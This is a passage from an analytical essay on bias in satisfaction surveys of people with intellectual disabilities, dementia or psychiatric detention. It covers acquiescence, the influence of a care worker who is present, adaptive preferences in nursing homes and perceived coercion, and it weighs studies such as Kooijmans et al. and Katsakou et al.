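
Five interviews with 42 questions each contain at most 210 questions, and nobody chose them to represent interviews in general. They show that interviewers can influence answers, but not how often this happens. We also can't tell from a transcript what Anne would have said if the interviewer had written down "never" after her first reply. The evidence of resistance has the same limits. Antaki (2015) examined 19 British police interviews with people with intellectual disabilities who had reported rape or sexual assault. Some of them disagreed with the police, so such people don't always submit, but they may still have submitted more often than other people would have.

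How often interviewers press people limits how many double yeses pressing can explain. If interviewers press people on 5% of questions, pressing could produce double yeses on at most 10% of reversed pairs, because each pair has two questions. The highest rate for a pair in Matikka and Vesala's study was about 36%. To account for all of that, interviewers would have had to press on at least 18% of the questions in that pair and get a false yes every time, which seems unlikely. Pressing could still account for a good part of the 36%, and interviewers can influence people in other ways, such as through the order of the questions or their tone of voice.

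Gudjonsson's test also supports the disposition theory because it follows a script. Everyone hears the same story, questions and criticism, so the higher yield of people with disabilities can't be the result of examiners rewording questions more often for them. This is the best evidence that the people themselves differ in some way, though the difference could be in memory rather than submissiveness. People may also experience the same script differently. An official-looking stranger with a list of questions may make one person curious but remind another of assessments he has failed.

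*Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* quotes Rapley and Antaki's complaint that researchers in the large surveys established acquiescence "in the absence of detailed transcripts". A table of percentages doesn't show how many yes answers came only after the interviewer had asked again. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the percentages wrong. Kilsby and colleagues conclude, more usefully, from the conversation analysts' work that someone should measure how much acquiescence occurs in practice.

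Critics of the disposition theory can also be too ready to accept a yes as sincere. In the same article, a woman gave loud, cheerful yeses when the interviewer asked about holding hands, spending time together, cuddling and kissing, then a firm no about sex. The article treats the yeses as sincere, partly because she laughed and nodded. Her no shows that she could refuse, but someone eager to please would also laugh and nod, so her enthusiasm doesn't settle whether she meant the yeses.

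Experiments on people without intellectual disabilities give the clearest evidence that a person's suggestibility varies with the circumstances of the interview. Shiels describes one from 1989, in which Gudjonsson and Hilton told some medical students that they should be able to answer most of the questions about a story. These students accepted more of the leading questions than students who were told less was expected of them. In another experiment, misleading information affected adults when they thought the questioner was an expert, but not significantly when they thought the questioner knew nothing about the event.

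On this evidence, difficult questions and the interviewer's conduct are better established as causes of agreement than a general disposition to submit. They also work together. A hard question leaves someone unsure of his answer, and when the interviewer repeats it, he concludes that his answer was wrong. Years of living under other people's rules may make him quicker to abandon that answer.

### What would tell the causes apart

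Each explanation implies that some changes to the interview should help more than others:

| Main cause | Simpler questions | A listener with no power over the person | The same listener, who accepts the first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition to submit | Little change | Less false agreement | Fewer changed answers, but first answers still lean towards yes |
| Difficulty | Less false agreement | Little change, unless people say yes to hide confusion | Little change |
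| Interviewer's conduct | Little change, unless interviewers reword less | Less false agreement, if the new listener presses less | Less false agreement |

Changing the listener can't separate submission from the effects of pressing, because a new listener may both seem less powerful and behave differently. A better test would keep the same interviewers and randomly assign them either to accept each first answer or to interview as usual. If people still agreed with both a question and its opposite when nobody pressed them, pressing couldn't be the whole explanation. Simplifying the questions for half of each group would show how much of the remaining agreement was due to difficulty.

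## Does the presence of a carer change the answer?

Young people at a Dutch treatment facility suspected in 2018 that the presence of care workers had changed residents' answers to a satisfaction survey. In *Why ask them?* (2025), Kooijmans recalls showing the results to their client council, a group of residents who speak for the others. The council members had expected much worse results, given how residents usually talked about the place. They pointed out that care workers had helped residents fill in the survey, and wondered whether everyone had understood it.

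Kooijmans, Langdon and Moonen (2022), in *Assisting children and youth with completing self-report instruments introduces bias*, randomly assigned residents of three treatment facilities to complete a survey alone, with their care worker, or with a research assistant they had never met. The survey's 17 items cover subjects such as autonomy, group atmosphere and how the resident gets on with carers. It uses simple language and five illustrated answer options, and the computer can read the questions aloud. Scores run from 0 to 4. Every item is positively worded, so anyone who agrees with everything will appear very satisfied.

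Kooijmans and colleagues approached 355 residents, and 134 (38%) consented. The analysis covers 120 of them, aged 11 to 23. IQ scores were available for only 64. Half of those scored below 70, and nearly all the others scored in the borderline range of 70 to 84. Nine of the 14 residents left out of the analysis were meant to complete the survey with a research assistant, but they completed it in one of the other two ways because pandemic restrictions kept outsiders away.

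| | Alone | With their care worker | With an unfamiliar research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 49 | 40 | 31 |
| Mean satisfaction (0 to 4) | 2.49 | 2.88 | 2.45 |
| Median | 2.53 | 3.00 | 2.41 |
| Standard deviation | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

Residents who had their care worker beside them scored an average of 0.39 points higher per item than those who were alone. This is a substantial effect, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Over 17 items, it is equivalent to moving nearly seven answers one step up the scale.

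The scores in the care worker group weren't normally distributed, so Kooijmans and colleagues used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which compares the groups by ranking everyone's scores. The three groups differed significantly (H = 12.2, p = 0.002, η² = 0.09), and the type of help was associated with about 9% of the variation in ranks. In follow-up tests, the care worker group scored significantly higher than the residents who were alone (p = 0.009) and those with a research assistant (p = 0.006). Those two groups did not differ significantly from each other (p = 1.00).

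Kooijmans and colleagues wanted at least 160 people, because they calculated that they needed 66 to detect a large effect and 159 to detect a medium one. The study had only 120, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The published means and standard deviations are compatible with a care worker's presence adding anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.63 points.

The nine exclusions can't explain the result. Even if all nine had given the highest possible score, the research assistant group's mean would have risen only to 2.80, still below 2.88. Randomisation makes the three groups comparable with one another, but the low consent rate is still a problem because the residents who refused might have reacted differently to a care worker.

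### What the stranger rules out

The research assistants followed the same procedure as the care workers, reading out each question and inviting an answer. If an adult's company or hearing the questions aloud made residents more positive, both assisted groups should have scored higher than the residents who were alone. Kooijmans and colleagues had predicted this, but only the residents assisted by care workers scored higher.

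The data show no sign that a stranger makes a difference (p = 1.00), but they do not rule out an effect. With groups of 49 and 31, they are compatible with a stranger lowering the average by about 0.35 or raising it by about 0.27.

Habitual acquiescence can't easily explain the gap either. It may well have raised scores in all three groups, because the wording was positive. But random assignment should have spread the habitual yes-sayers fairly evenly across the groups, so something about the care worker must have made the difference.

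Residents may answer a care worker differently from a stranger for reasons other than deference. She has power over the resident, but she may also be fond of him, know how to explain a question to him, and have an interest in how the facility scores. Kooijmans and colleagues told the care workers to keep to the survey manual, but the scores don't show whether they did. Antaki and colleagues recorded staff departing from neutrality in ways that seemed to prompt favourable answers. A worker who nods at praise and frowns at criticism could raise scores even among residents who aren't afraid of her.

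The averages also don't show how many residents changed their answers, since each completed the survey under only one condition. Everyone may have given slightly higher scores, or half may have raised theirs by 0.78 while the rest didn't change theirs. Scores varied less in the care worker group, as would happen if the most critical residents had softened their answers most, but the difference in spread was not statistically significant.

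### Residents' own explanations

Kooijmans and colleagues then asked 17 residents what they thought of the results, in three online focus groups and five individual interviews. Most weren't surprised. Almost all said it can be daunting to criticise the care in front of a care worker, who may take it as insolence. One 17-year-old girl had made a decision that her care worker thought was unwise, and he and everyone around her got angry. She had felt insecure about answering such questions with him ever since.

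Very few of the others could give an example of a care worker reacting angrily to criticism, and many described workers who encouraged them to be honest. Kooijmans and colleagues infer that the fear is widespread but has no direct justification. Residents may also find it hard to test the fear, because those who keep their criticism to themselves never find out how the worker would have reacted.

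Other residents wanted to spare the worker's feelings. A 13-year-old boy said of care workers that "you don't want to offend them or anything". This isn't quite deference, because it doesn't depend on the worker's power, and people do the same for friends. As far as Kooijmans and colleagues know, nobody had previously identified empathy as a source of bias in survey answers. A promise that criticism will have no consequences may reassure a frightened resident, but it won't help one who is worried about hurting someone's feelings.

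Residents also depend on care workers for family contact, daily activities and access to therapy. Care workers' reports on their progress can affect when they go home. A 15-year-old boy explained why he didn't complain: "what if they think I'm not doing ok in here?" He was worried that his answers to a survey about the facility would be used to assess him.

These explanations are plausible, but they are weak evidence of what happened in the experiment. The residents had already seen the results, and they answered a multiple-choice poll listing possible causes before discussing them. Thirteen of the 17 were members of client councils, and a client council had first suspected the care workers' influence. Many also claimed that they were always honest themselves and that the problem lay with other people. That may be true, or they may have found it easier to admit to something by attributing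 it to others.

Some participants doubted that the lower scores were the honest ones. A 17-year-old boy thought that residents answering alone "might give very low scores on purpose". Another said that nobody checks whether a person who is alone has understood the questions, so they may answer anything to get the survey over with.

Carelessness is the less convincing of these two objections. Random answers on a scale from 0 to 4 average 2, so they would lower the score. But about 44% of the residents who were alone would have had to answer at random to bring a true average of 2.88 down to 2.49. Having someone read out each question should have made residents more careful, yet those with a research assistant scored no higher. Deliberate exaggeration fits the results better, because residents might exaggerate both to a stranger and when alone.

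Several residents trusted their own care worker most. A 20-year-old woman said she felt most comfortable with hers, who could also put things right. The participants generally believed that a good relationship removes most of the pressure to be positive, which is a reasonable guess, but Kooijmans and colleagues didn't test it. Trust also doesn't guarantee that criticism will achieve anything. One boy told his worker that staff should come and chat with him more often, but she never passed it on to the team.

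Most participants wanted residents to choose who helps them, and some suggested trained peers. Few wanted everyone to answer alone, because many of their peers couldn't read well enough or struggled to express an opinion without help.

### Staff and fellow patients as interviewers

In *Comparison of Patient and Staff Surveys of Consumer Satisfaction*, Polowczyk, Brutus and colleagues (1993) made a similar comparison in mental health services, with fellow patients in place of strangers. They reported that surveys run by patients produced different findings from surveys run by staff. They called these findings preliminary and thought that involving patients might make such surveys more valid.

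Clark, Scott and colleagues (1999) ran a randomised version in Toronto, reported in *Effects of Client Interviewers on Client-Reported Satisfaction With Mental Health Services*. At each of two outpatient facilities, they hired and trained two staff members and two clients as interviewers. They randomly assigned 120 clients with major mental illness to either a staff interviewer or a client interviewer. Each client answered 22 questions about their case manager, the worker who coordinates their care, and the same 22 about their doctors. Scores again ran from 0 to 4.

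Clients gave their case managers an average rating of 3.12 when talking to staff and 3.08 when talking to another client. For doctors, the averages were 3.02 and 2.87. Neither difference was statistically significant. The differences were about 0.07 and 0.23 standard deviations, compared with about 0.65 for the Dutch care workers.

However, clients gave significantly more answers of 0 to fellow clients than to staff (p = 0.026), with no matching difference in answers of 4. The averages can still be similar. If a client lowers five of 22 answers from 2 to 0, his average falls by 0.45, but if only one client in ten does so, the group's average falls by less than 0.05. A service that looked only at average satisfaction would miss these clients, who are probably the ones it most needs to hear from.

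The finding is tentative, since Clark and colleagues ran several tests and had only four client interviewers. One especially sympathetic interviewer could have drawn out much of the extra criticism. Clients interviewed by fellow clients had also been ill for longer, but adjusting for this didn't change the result.

Giffin (1995), in *A comparison of consumer-administered and staff-administered client satisfaction surveys in mental health*, found no significant difference between 25 questionnaires administered by clients and 32 administered by staff. With samples this small, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more, which is larger than the gap in the Dutch study. The result is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but little evidence for or against a moderate one.

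Simpson and House (2002), in *Involving users in the delivery and evaluation of mental health services*, found two studies of patients as interviewers and concluded that clients report less satisfaction to fellow patients. Clark and colleagues' averages don't support so strong a claim. Nilsen, Myrhaug and colleagues (2006), in *Consumer involvement in the development of healthcare policy and research*, a review for the medical evidence network Cochrane, also found two trials. They describe small differences in the same direction and rate the evidence as low quality.

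The effect is in the same direction as in the Dutch study but much smaller. One likely reason is that the Toronto interviewers had been hired for the job. A client talking to a staff interviewer was probably not talking to the case manager he was rating, whereas the Dutch residents were rating their care in front of someone who provided it. If the effect comes from depending on the particular listener, most of the Toronto staff interviewers may have been closer to the Dutch research assistants than to the Dutch care workers.

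The people studied were different too. The Toronto clients were outpatients who went home, and Clark and colleagues excluded anyone with a cognitive impairment. They also note that dissatisfied clients may already have left the service, in which case fewer of those remaining would have had serious criticism to hide. Simpson and House excluded services for people with learning disabilities and forensic services, which treat offenders, so their conclusion can't be extended to either. No study has separated the effect of the listener's power from that of the respondent's disability.

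### No known true score

It is tempting to call the lower scores the honest ones, but neither the Dutch experiment nor the Toronto one can establish that. Suppose that *T* is the average residents would give if nothing distorted their answers, and that each condition adds its own distortion *b*, which can be positive or negative. The three Dutch results are then

$$T + b_{\text{alone}} = 2.49, \qquad T + b_{\text{worker}} = 2.88, \qquad T + b_{\text{stranger}} = 2.45$$

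The three equations have four unknowns. Subtracting the first from the second shows that a care worker adds 0.39 more distortion than being alone does, but the true average, *T*, cancels out, so the results fit any value of *T*. If *T* is 2.49, care workers inflate the scores. If it is 2.88, residents score too harshly when their care worker isn't there. *T* could also be 2.2, with all three groups scoring too positively, because acquiescence on 17 positively worded items would raise every score.

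Inflation by care workers is still the most likely explanation. Most of the residents' explanations support it, and residents gave almost the same scores alone as with a stranger, even though those situations differ in most other respects. For the care worker scores to be accurate, residents would have to exaggerate their complaints by about the same amount both alone and with a stranger. Kooijmans and colleagues also favour inflation, but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

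Feedback given to fellow patients isn't a true measure of satisfaction either. Clark and colleagues suggest that clients may be more honest with fellow patients, but Simpson and House point out that clients may also express dissatisfaction because they think a fellow patient would approve.

Someone who knows the person well could answer for him, but that only adds another opinion. Kooijmans cites research in which relatives and carers reported mental health problems in 24% of a group of people with intellectual disabilities, while almost 68% of the group reported such problems themselves. He argues that on many subjects it isn't clear who is right, and that researchers should collect both views but ask the person first.

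Independent evidence about the quality of care is more useful. According to *Measuring resident satisfaction more accurately*, a trade press article from I Advance Senior Care, studies at the University of California, Los Angeles found that nursing home residents tended to answer satisfaction questions favourably despite known problems with their care. Their answers also changed little when care objectively improved. This shows that satisfaction can be a poor guide to the quality of care, but the residents weren't necessarily hiding their feelings. Some may have expected so little that they were sincerely content.

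A service can compare homes without knowing their true scores if the distortion is the same in each, but often it is not. If care workers help 90% of residents in one home and 20% in another, and their presence adds 0.39 points, the first home will score about 0.27 higher even if the residents of both are equally satisfied. Recording who was present would let the service compare responses given in similar circumstances, but the log on the house tablet has no field for this.

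## How do dementia and long residence in a care home affect ratings?

Two nursing home residents, Ruth and Edith, might each tell a stranger in private that she is satisfied with the help she gets to use the toilet. Ruth has dementia and says yes after losing track of the question halfway through. Edith understands the question, but she has lived in the home for six years, staff take her to the toilet once a day, and she no longer imagines that they might do it more often.

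A survey would count both women as satisfied, but only Ruth has shown a response style, because she would have said yes whatever the question was. Edith's answer depends on what the interviewer asks, and she may well complain about the soup. A few more questions would separate them:

| Question | Ruth | Edith |
|---|---|---|
| Are you satisfied with the help you get? | Yes | Yes |
| Are you unhappy with the help you get? | Yes | No |
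| How often do staff help you? | She can't say | Once a day |
| How often would you like them to? | She can't say | Once a day |

Pairing a statement with its reverse reveals Ruth's acquiescence, because she agrees with both. The pair can't reveal Edith's low expectations, because her answers are consistent and sincere, and better wording won't raise those expectations. Many real residents probably resemble both women, since people with dementia can also get used to poor care.

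### Losing track of the question

Researchers often grade cognitive impairment with the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), a 30-point test of memory, orientation and comprehension on which lower scores mean greater impairment. For *Effects of age and cognitive function on data quality of standardized surveys*, Kutschar, Weichbold and Osterbrink (2019) used it to group 659 residents of 13 German nursing homes before asking them about pain. They classed the 519 residents who scored 18 to 30 as having no or mild impairment, and the 140 who scored 10 to 17 as having moderate impairment. Interviewers from outside the homes read out simplified questions while the residents followed on paper.

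Residents with no or mild impairment gave no usable answer to 3.98% of the questions, or about one of the 32, compared with 11.85%, or about four, for those with moderate impairment. Moderate impairment is a poor reason to leave someone out of a survey, since residents in that group still gave usable answers to nearly nine in ten questions.

But these figures measure only missing answers, so a resident who says yes to a question she hasn't understood counts as having answered it. The more often confused residents say yes instead of "I don't know", the more the 11.85% understates their difficulty. Kutschar and colleagues also didn't interview the 256 residents who scored below 10 on the test, more than a quarter of those who took it.

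The direct evidence on acquiescence in later life comes from personality questionnaires, not from studies of nursing home residents. In a sample of 1,071 German adults aged 56 to 75, those who did worse on a timed test of matching symbols to digits were more acquiescent on a ten-item questionnaire. Their raw answers didn't sort into the five usual personality traits until the researchers corrected for acquiescence. *Can you tell people's cognitive ability level from their response patterns* also reports a link between acquiescence and lower cognitive ability.

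This may not hold generally. *Who agrees more* describes earlier research on who acquiesces, and why, as inconclusive. For example, better-educated people acquiesced less in German and American samples but more in a Czech one.

People can start having trouble with questionnaires before they are diagnosed with dementia. Schneider, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Atypical survey response patterns as early indicators of dementia onset*, followed 76,350 people aged 50 or over without dementia at the start of eight long-running studies. Each additional standard deviation of random error in a person's answers was associated with a 25% higher rate of later dementia, or 14% after adjusting for scores on cognitive tests at the start. A preference for the ends of the scale, which is a true response style, didn't predict dementia.

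Schneider and colleagues didn't measure acquiescence separately, and may have counted some of it as random error. They reversed the scores of negatively worded items before looking for inconsistency, so a person who agreed with everything on a scale with both positive and negative items would have looked erratic. Their results therefore suggest that people answer less coherently as dementia approaches, but don't show whether they also say yes more often.

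Simmons, Schnelle and colleagues noted in *Selecting nursing home residents for satisfaction surveys* (1997) that researchers often exclude cognitively impaired residents from interviews about their care because of a general belief about such residents. It is fairer to select residents by how accurately they answer, since observers can check some answers by watching what staff do. A study of 177 incontinent residents, *The identification of residents capable of accurately describing daily care* (2001), offered a quick way to do this, which was to interview those who scored 2 or more on four orientation items that American nursing homes already record. This rule picked out 64% of the accurate residents and rejected 75% of the inaccurate ones.

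Suppose that 60 of a home's 100 residents can describe their care accurately. The rule would select about 38 of them and 10 of the other 40. The share of interviewees who can describe their care accurately would rise from 60% to 79%, but the interviews would exclude about 22 residents who could also have done so. That loss may be acceptable in an audit of toileting, but it is serious in a survey meant to give residents a say.

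Some of the confusion also comes from the questions. *What the Resident Meant to Say* reports interviews in which 29 nursing home residents explained how they understood draft survey items. The interviews revealed 61 problems with particular items, and some items went through as many as five versions.

Many residents with cognitive impairment can criticise when asked about something concrete. In one project, researchers interviewed residents about the food without excluding anyone for cognitive impairment. 89% of 163 residents completed the interview and 65% complained. Those who complained also ate less of their meals, which suggests that their complaints were sincere. The residents who didn't complain were more cognitively impaired, and may have acquiesced, forgotten the meals, or liked the food.

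### Comparing help received with help wanted

*Strategies to measure nursing home residents' satisfaction and preferences* (Simmons and Schnelle, 1999) tested alternatives to asking residents whether they were satisfied. Simmons and Schnelle used four methods to measure how well 111 incontinent residents felt that staff met their needs, then compared the results with direct observations of care. One method used questions containing the word "satisfaction", and the other three used questions about what residents preferred.

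The satisfaction questions had the worst *ceiling effects*, meaning that so many people gave the best possible answer that scores had little room to rise. By two of the four methods, residents' needs looked largely met, yet observers saw staff providing care infrequently. Residents' reports of met needs were also more consistent over time than their reports of unmet needs. Ruth would be consistent if she always said yes, and so would Edith if she never wanted more, so consistency, which researchers usually take as a good sign, may not mean that residents' needs were met.

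Levy-Storms, Schnelle and Simmons (2002), in *A Comparison of Methods to Assess Nursing Home Residents' Unmet Needs*, asked 70 residents about seven areas of daily care. They used direct questions about satisfaction, comparisons between the care residents wanted and the care they thought they got, and open-ended questions about what residents would change. In most areas, the comparisons and the open-ended questions each identified significantly more residents with unmet needs than the satisfaction questions did. Levy-Storms and colleagues found the open-ended answers most useful for tailoring care to a person, and the comparisons most useful for deciding how often to provide it.

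A higher count isn't necessarily more accurate. When asked how often she would like help, a resident who is content with two trips may say three, since she loses nothing by asking for more. But staff at least learn from her answer what to change.

The comparison produces a *discrepancy score*, which I Advance Senior Care illustrates with a resident who gets help to the toilet once a day and would like it three times:

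$$\text{received} - \text{wanted} = 1 - 3 = -2$$

A negative score means that the resident wants more help than she gets, zero means that she gets as much as she wants, and a positive score would mean that staff help her more often than she would like. (The article's written instructions subtract in the opposite order, but its example and its interpretation of negative scores both require subtracting the help she wants from the help she gets.) A home should look at individual scores before averaging them, because a resident at −2 and another at +2 average to zero, which looks ideal even though neither gets the amount of help she wants.

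Acquiescence can't easily distort this score, because "yes" doesn't answer "how many times?" But a resident who can't follow the questions may say "three" to both, which also produces a score of zero, and one who wants to protect the staff can exaggerate how often they come.

The strongest test of the method was a randomised trial reported in *Resident and Family Satisfaction With Incontinence and Mobility Care* (Simmons and Ouslander, 2005). For eight weeks, research staff helped incontinent residents to use the toilet and walk, often enough to improve continence and mobility in the treatment group as a whole. The improvement showed in the residents' discrepancy scores but not in answers to the satisfaction questions, which were favourable. Relatives were little help, since few of them knew how often staff provided this care.

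The trial has serious weaknesses. PEDro, a database that grades physiotherapy trials, gives Simmons and Ouslander's trial 3 out of 10, partly because the groups weren't comparable at the start and the people assessing them knew who had received the extra help. Residents also knew whether they had received it, and may have reported more frequent help because they could tell that the researchers hoped to hear it. But residents eager to please should also have reported being more satisfied, which they didn't. A ceiling effect explains this best, since answers could hardly improve if nearly everyone was already satisfied.

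### Wanting less

The discrepancy score would fail with Edith. She gets one trip to the toilet a day and wants one, so she scores zero. To see what her score leaves out, it helps to add a third number, the amount of help she needs:

$$\text{received} - \text{needed} = (\text{received} - \text{wanted}) + (\text{wanted} - \text{needed})$$

Expert guidelines recommend that staff take incontinent residents to the toilet, or check and change them, every two hours. That is six times over a 12-hour day, so Edith, who gets one trip, is five short. When she first moved in, she might have wanted three trips and would have reported two of the five as missing. Now she wants only the one she gets, so she would report none missing, even though her care hasn't improved. Anyone who relied on her ratings to decide how to treat her, or to train an assistant, would conclude that one trip a day was enough.

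There is some evidence that real residents resemble her. *Resident Characteristics Related to the Lack of Morning Care Provision* (Simmons, Durkin and colleagues, 2012) studied 169 long-stay residents of four American homes. They had an average MMSE score of 15.4 and had lived there for an average of 3.4 years. About once a week for 12 weeks, observers spent the morning recording whether staff helped each resident to get up, get dressed, and use the toilet or change. In 40% of 5,118 observations, staff neither gave the help nor spoke to the resident about it. Excluding tasks that residents did themselves raises the figure to 43%.

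Once a month, researchers privately asked the residents whether they would like help with their care earlier, later, or at about the same time. Between 75% and 87%, depending on the type of care, consistently said they wanted no change. The results were similar among the 65 residents who scored 18 or more on the MMSE, so poor comprehension probably isn't the main reason for these answers. Staff almost always responded when a resident asked for help, but residents seldom asked.

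Simmons and colleagues suggest that residents had come to expect less. They also cite earlier research, including the 2005 trial, in which residents wanted roughly as much help as they were getting, and less than they needed to stay dry. The help they wanted and the help they got presumably still differed somewhat, since the discrepancy scores in that trial had room to improve.

The wording of the 2012 question weakens this interpretation. It asked about timing, so a resident who wanted to go to the toilet more often had no suitable answer. "About the same time" was also the last option, and Rubin found that many adults with intellectual disabilities tended to repeat the last one they heard. Some residents may have liked a lie-in, although their care plans didn't mention it.

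Fear is another possibility. In *Choice on the menu in residential aged care*, residents said they did not complain because they feared retribution from managers. The private interviews in the 2012 study should have reduced that fear but may not have removed it. Unlike Edith, who has no complaint to hide, a frightened resident still wants more help and might tell somebody she trusts.

The evidence is weakest on the effect of time spent in the home. Simmons and colleagues found that residents who had lived in the homes longer were more likely to go without morning care, but they didn't interview anyone on arrival and again years later. Residents may have developed low expectations in the home, or they may have had them already after a hospital stay or a hard life. Asking new residents how much help they want, and asking again every six months, would help to settle this.

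In *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants*, a study of care homes in the Chinese province of Hunan, a nursing assistant described an older woman whose preference had changed. The woman used to dislike lying in bed and insisted on sitting in her wheelchair. Then she broke her leg and couldn't use the wheelchair. By the time of the interview she had got used to staying in bed, and she refused the chair when staff offered it. The assistant attributed her refusal to habit, but the woman may have been in pain or afraid of another fall.

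Philosophers disagree about whether anyone may discount contentment of this kind. Jon Elster compared it to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He called such preferences adaptive because people unconsciously adjust them to fit what is available. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people who live with long deprivation learn to take pleasure in very little, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to how well their lives are going. Martha Nussbaum concluded that societies should look instead at what people are able to do and be. Critics find this disrespectful. Elizabeth Barnes objected that the same reasoning lets outsiders dismiss disabled people who say they are happy with their lives, and Uma Narayan argued that women who choose among bad options are still choosing. *Perspectives of Nursing Home Residents on Restrictive Measures* offers the critics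 some support, since it interprets residents' acceptance of pandemic rules as a decision to put safety before freedom rather than as mere compliance. Edith is the authority on how she feels, as the critics would say, but Sen and Nussbaum are right that her feelings don't show whether the home is looking after her properly.

A home can respect both points by believing Edith's rating and checking her care separately. Simmons and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly watch what staff do, and suggest residents may ask for more once staff routinely offer them choices. Staff could take Edith to the toilet every two hours for a few weeks, then ask her again how often she would like to go. If she still says once a day, she will at least have more frequent help to compare it with.

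## Do prisoners and detained patients rate too kindly or too harshly?

Detained psychiatric patients tend to rate their hospitals lower than voluntary patients do, and prisoners in England and Wales rate the fairness of their treatment slightly below neutral. Both groups depend on staff even more than Edith does. Staff can lock them in a room or hold them down, and what staff write about them can affect when they leave. The presence of a care worker seemed to raise ratings in the Dutch treatment facilities, but these lower ratings suggest that power over people doesn't always have that effect.

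A low rating can still be too harsh or too kind. Someone who gives his ward 3 out of 10 may be describing a bad ward accurately. He may think it deserves a 6 but mark it down to get back at the people who locked him in. Or he may think it deserves a 0 but not dare to say so.

### Detained patients in England

Katsakou, Bowers and colleagues (2010), in *Coercion and Treatment Satisfaction Among Involuntary Patients*, followed detained patients from 67 acute wards in 22 English hospitals. Of 1,570 eligible patients, 778 agreed to take part. Researchers interviewed them within a week of admission and tried to interview them again after a month, three months and a year. Each time, the patients used a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (yes, entirely) to answer seven questions about their hospital treatment, such as "Has treatment been helpful for you?"

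| | Within a week | One month | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People interviewed | 778 | 546 | 473 | 396 |
| Mean satisfaction (0 to 10) | 5.51 | 5.81 | 6.03 | 5.81 |
| Share scoring above 5 | 58% | 63% | 66% | 63% |

More than half of these involuntarily detained patients rated their treatment in the upper half of the scale. Their ratings at the first interview varied widely, though. The standard deviation was 2.90, about what an even spread from 0 to 10 would give, so few patients gave a rating close to the average of 5.51.

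Satisfaction rose slightly over the first three months. By then 39% of the patients had dropped out, which could have raised the average if the least satisfied left first. Katsakou and colleagues used a statistical model that accounts for people who leave after giving a low score, but not for people whose opinion falls after one interview and who then refuse the next.

Voluntary inpatients in five European countries averaged 7.33 at admission on the same scale, nearly two points more than the detained patients. But voluntary patients in a London sample averaged 6.15 three months after leaving hospital, barely more than the detained patients' 6.03 three months after they arrived. These comparisons involve different hospitals and probably different illnesses, so they can't show how much detention itself lowers a rating.

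Because all seven questions are positively worded, a patient who says yes to everything scores 10. If a fifth of the patients had answered this way out of habit, the other four-fifths would have averaged 4.4, below the middle of the scale. Nobody knows whether any of them did, but a modestly positive average doesn't rule out a lot of acquiescence.

Deference explains the ratings of particular staff less well. At every interview, patients gave their lowest ratings when asked whether their psychiatrist understood them and took an interest in their treatment, and their highest when asked whether they had pleasant relations with other staff. At the first interview, the averages were 4.76 and 6.79. The psychiatrist usually has the most say over how long a patient stays, so patients answering to please the powerful should have rated the psychiatrist higher than other staff. But it is easier to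 be pleasant to someone than to understand them, and the patients were talking to researchers, not to the psychiatrist.

Patients whom the hospital could hold for up to six months were also less satisfied than those on orders of 28 days or less, although they had more to lose by complaining. In later interviews, that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

### Putting a number on coercion

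Legal status only roughly indicates how coerced a person feels. A review cited in *Investigating the Associations between Patient-Reported Quality of Care and Perceived Coercion* (2024), a study of Norwegian wards, found that about a quarter of voluntary inpatients felt coerced and about a quarter of involuntary ones did not. Researchers therefore ask patients how coerced they feel, usually with one of three instruments.

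The MacArthur Perceived Coercion Scale covers five aspects of hospital admission: influence, control, choice, freedom, and whose idea it was. Scores run from 0 to 5, and 5 means the patient felt he had no say in any of them. *Perceptions of procedural justice and coercion among forensic psychiatric patients* describes a version for patients who have come through the courts, with questions such as "How much influence do you have on your personal and legal/health situation?" This version also includes questions about persuasion, inducements, threats and force.

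On the Coercion Ladder, patients make a single mark between 1 and 10. *Perceived coercion in psychiatric hospital admission* gives the bottom of the scale as "I came totally on my own will and initiative". In *A cross-sectional study of experienced coercion in adolescent mental health inpatients*, researchers told young people to treat the two ends as the least and the most coercion they could imagine. A boy whom staff have pinned to the floor may therefore give a locked door a lower score than a boy who has never been in hospital, such as 4 instead of 9.

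Katsakou and colleagues used both measures. On the MacArthur scale, 73% of the patients had the highest possible score at admission, but only 35% chose the top of the ladder and 18% chose the bottom. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.43. Some of the 18% may have been right, because the study included people who had come in voluntarily and whom doctors detained within the following week. The MacArthur scale also gives the same score to a patient whose family talked him into the ambulance and one whom the police carried there, if neither felt he had any choice. Katsakou and colleagues cite Nordic research suggesting that acutely ill patients may find the scale's concepts too abstract.

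Patients can feel that they had no say in coming to hospital and still be satisfied that it helped them. If 73% of the patients had the highest coercion score and 58% rated their treatment above 5, at least 31% must be in both groups, assuming that patients with missing answers resembled the rest.

The third instrument, the Experienced Coercion Scale, has 15 statements, and patients rate their agreement with each from 0 to 4. It can apply to any stage of a hospital stay, but it focuses on patients' negative feelings and judgements about their treatment. It therefore partly measures dissatisfaction, so people with high scores are unlikely to be happy with the ward.

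### Lower ratings from patients who feel forced

In Katsakou and colleagues' study, patients who rated themselves as more coerced on the ladder, either at admission or during treatment, were less satisfied at later interviews. Patients who said staff had restrained them, given them medication by force or shut them in a seclusion room were also less satisfied. Patients whose symptoms had improved more in the first month were more satisfied.

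The researchers also looked for restraint, forced medication and seclusion in the medical records, and found no link between those entries and satisfaction. Patients' reports matched the records more often than chance would predict, but with about 500 patients, the published test result corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2. Staff may not have recorded some incidents. Katsakou and colleagues prefer another explanation, that patients' feelings depend less on the coercive measure itself than on how staff explain it and whether they listen. That is plausible, but unhappy patients may also be more likely both to describe an incident as force and to give the ward a low score, which would produce the same pattern.

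On the Norwegian wards, 169 patients returned a questionnaire in their last three days before discharge, and 130 had answered enough of it for the main comparison. Of these 130, 26 scored 2 or more out of 4 on the Experienced Coercion Scale, which counts as high. They rated the care lower than the other 104 on all six aspects the questionnaire covered, and the difference was statistically significant on five. Legal status mattered less, as involuntary patients gave significantly lower ratings than voluntary ones on only two aspects, how staff treated them and how far they could take part in decisions.

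Similarly, among 240 psychiatric inpatients in the United States, those who felt more coerced or had been admitted involuntarily were less satisfied. Patients who said a hospital had ever refused them a medication they asked for were also less satisfied with their current care. Ratings of current care may therefore partly reflect grievances about earlier care.

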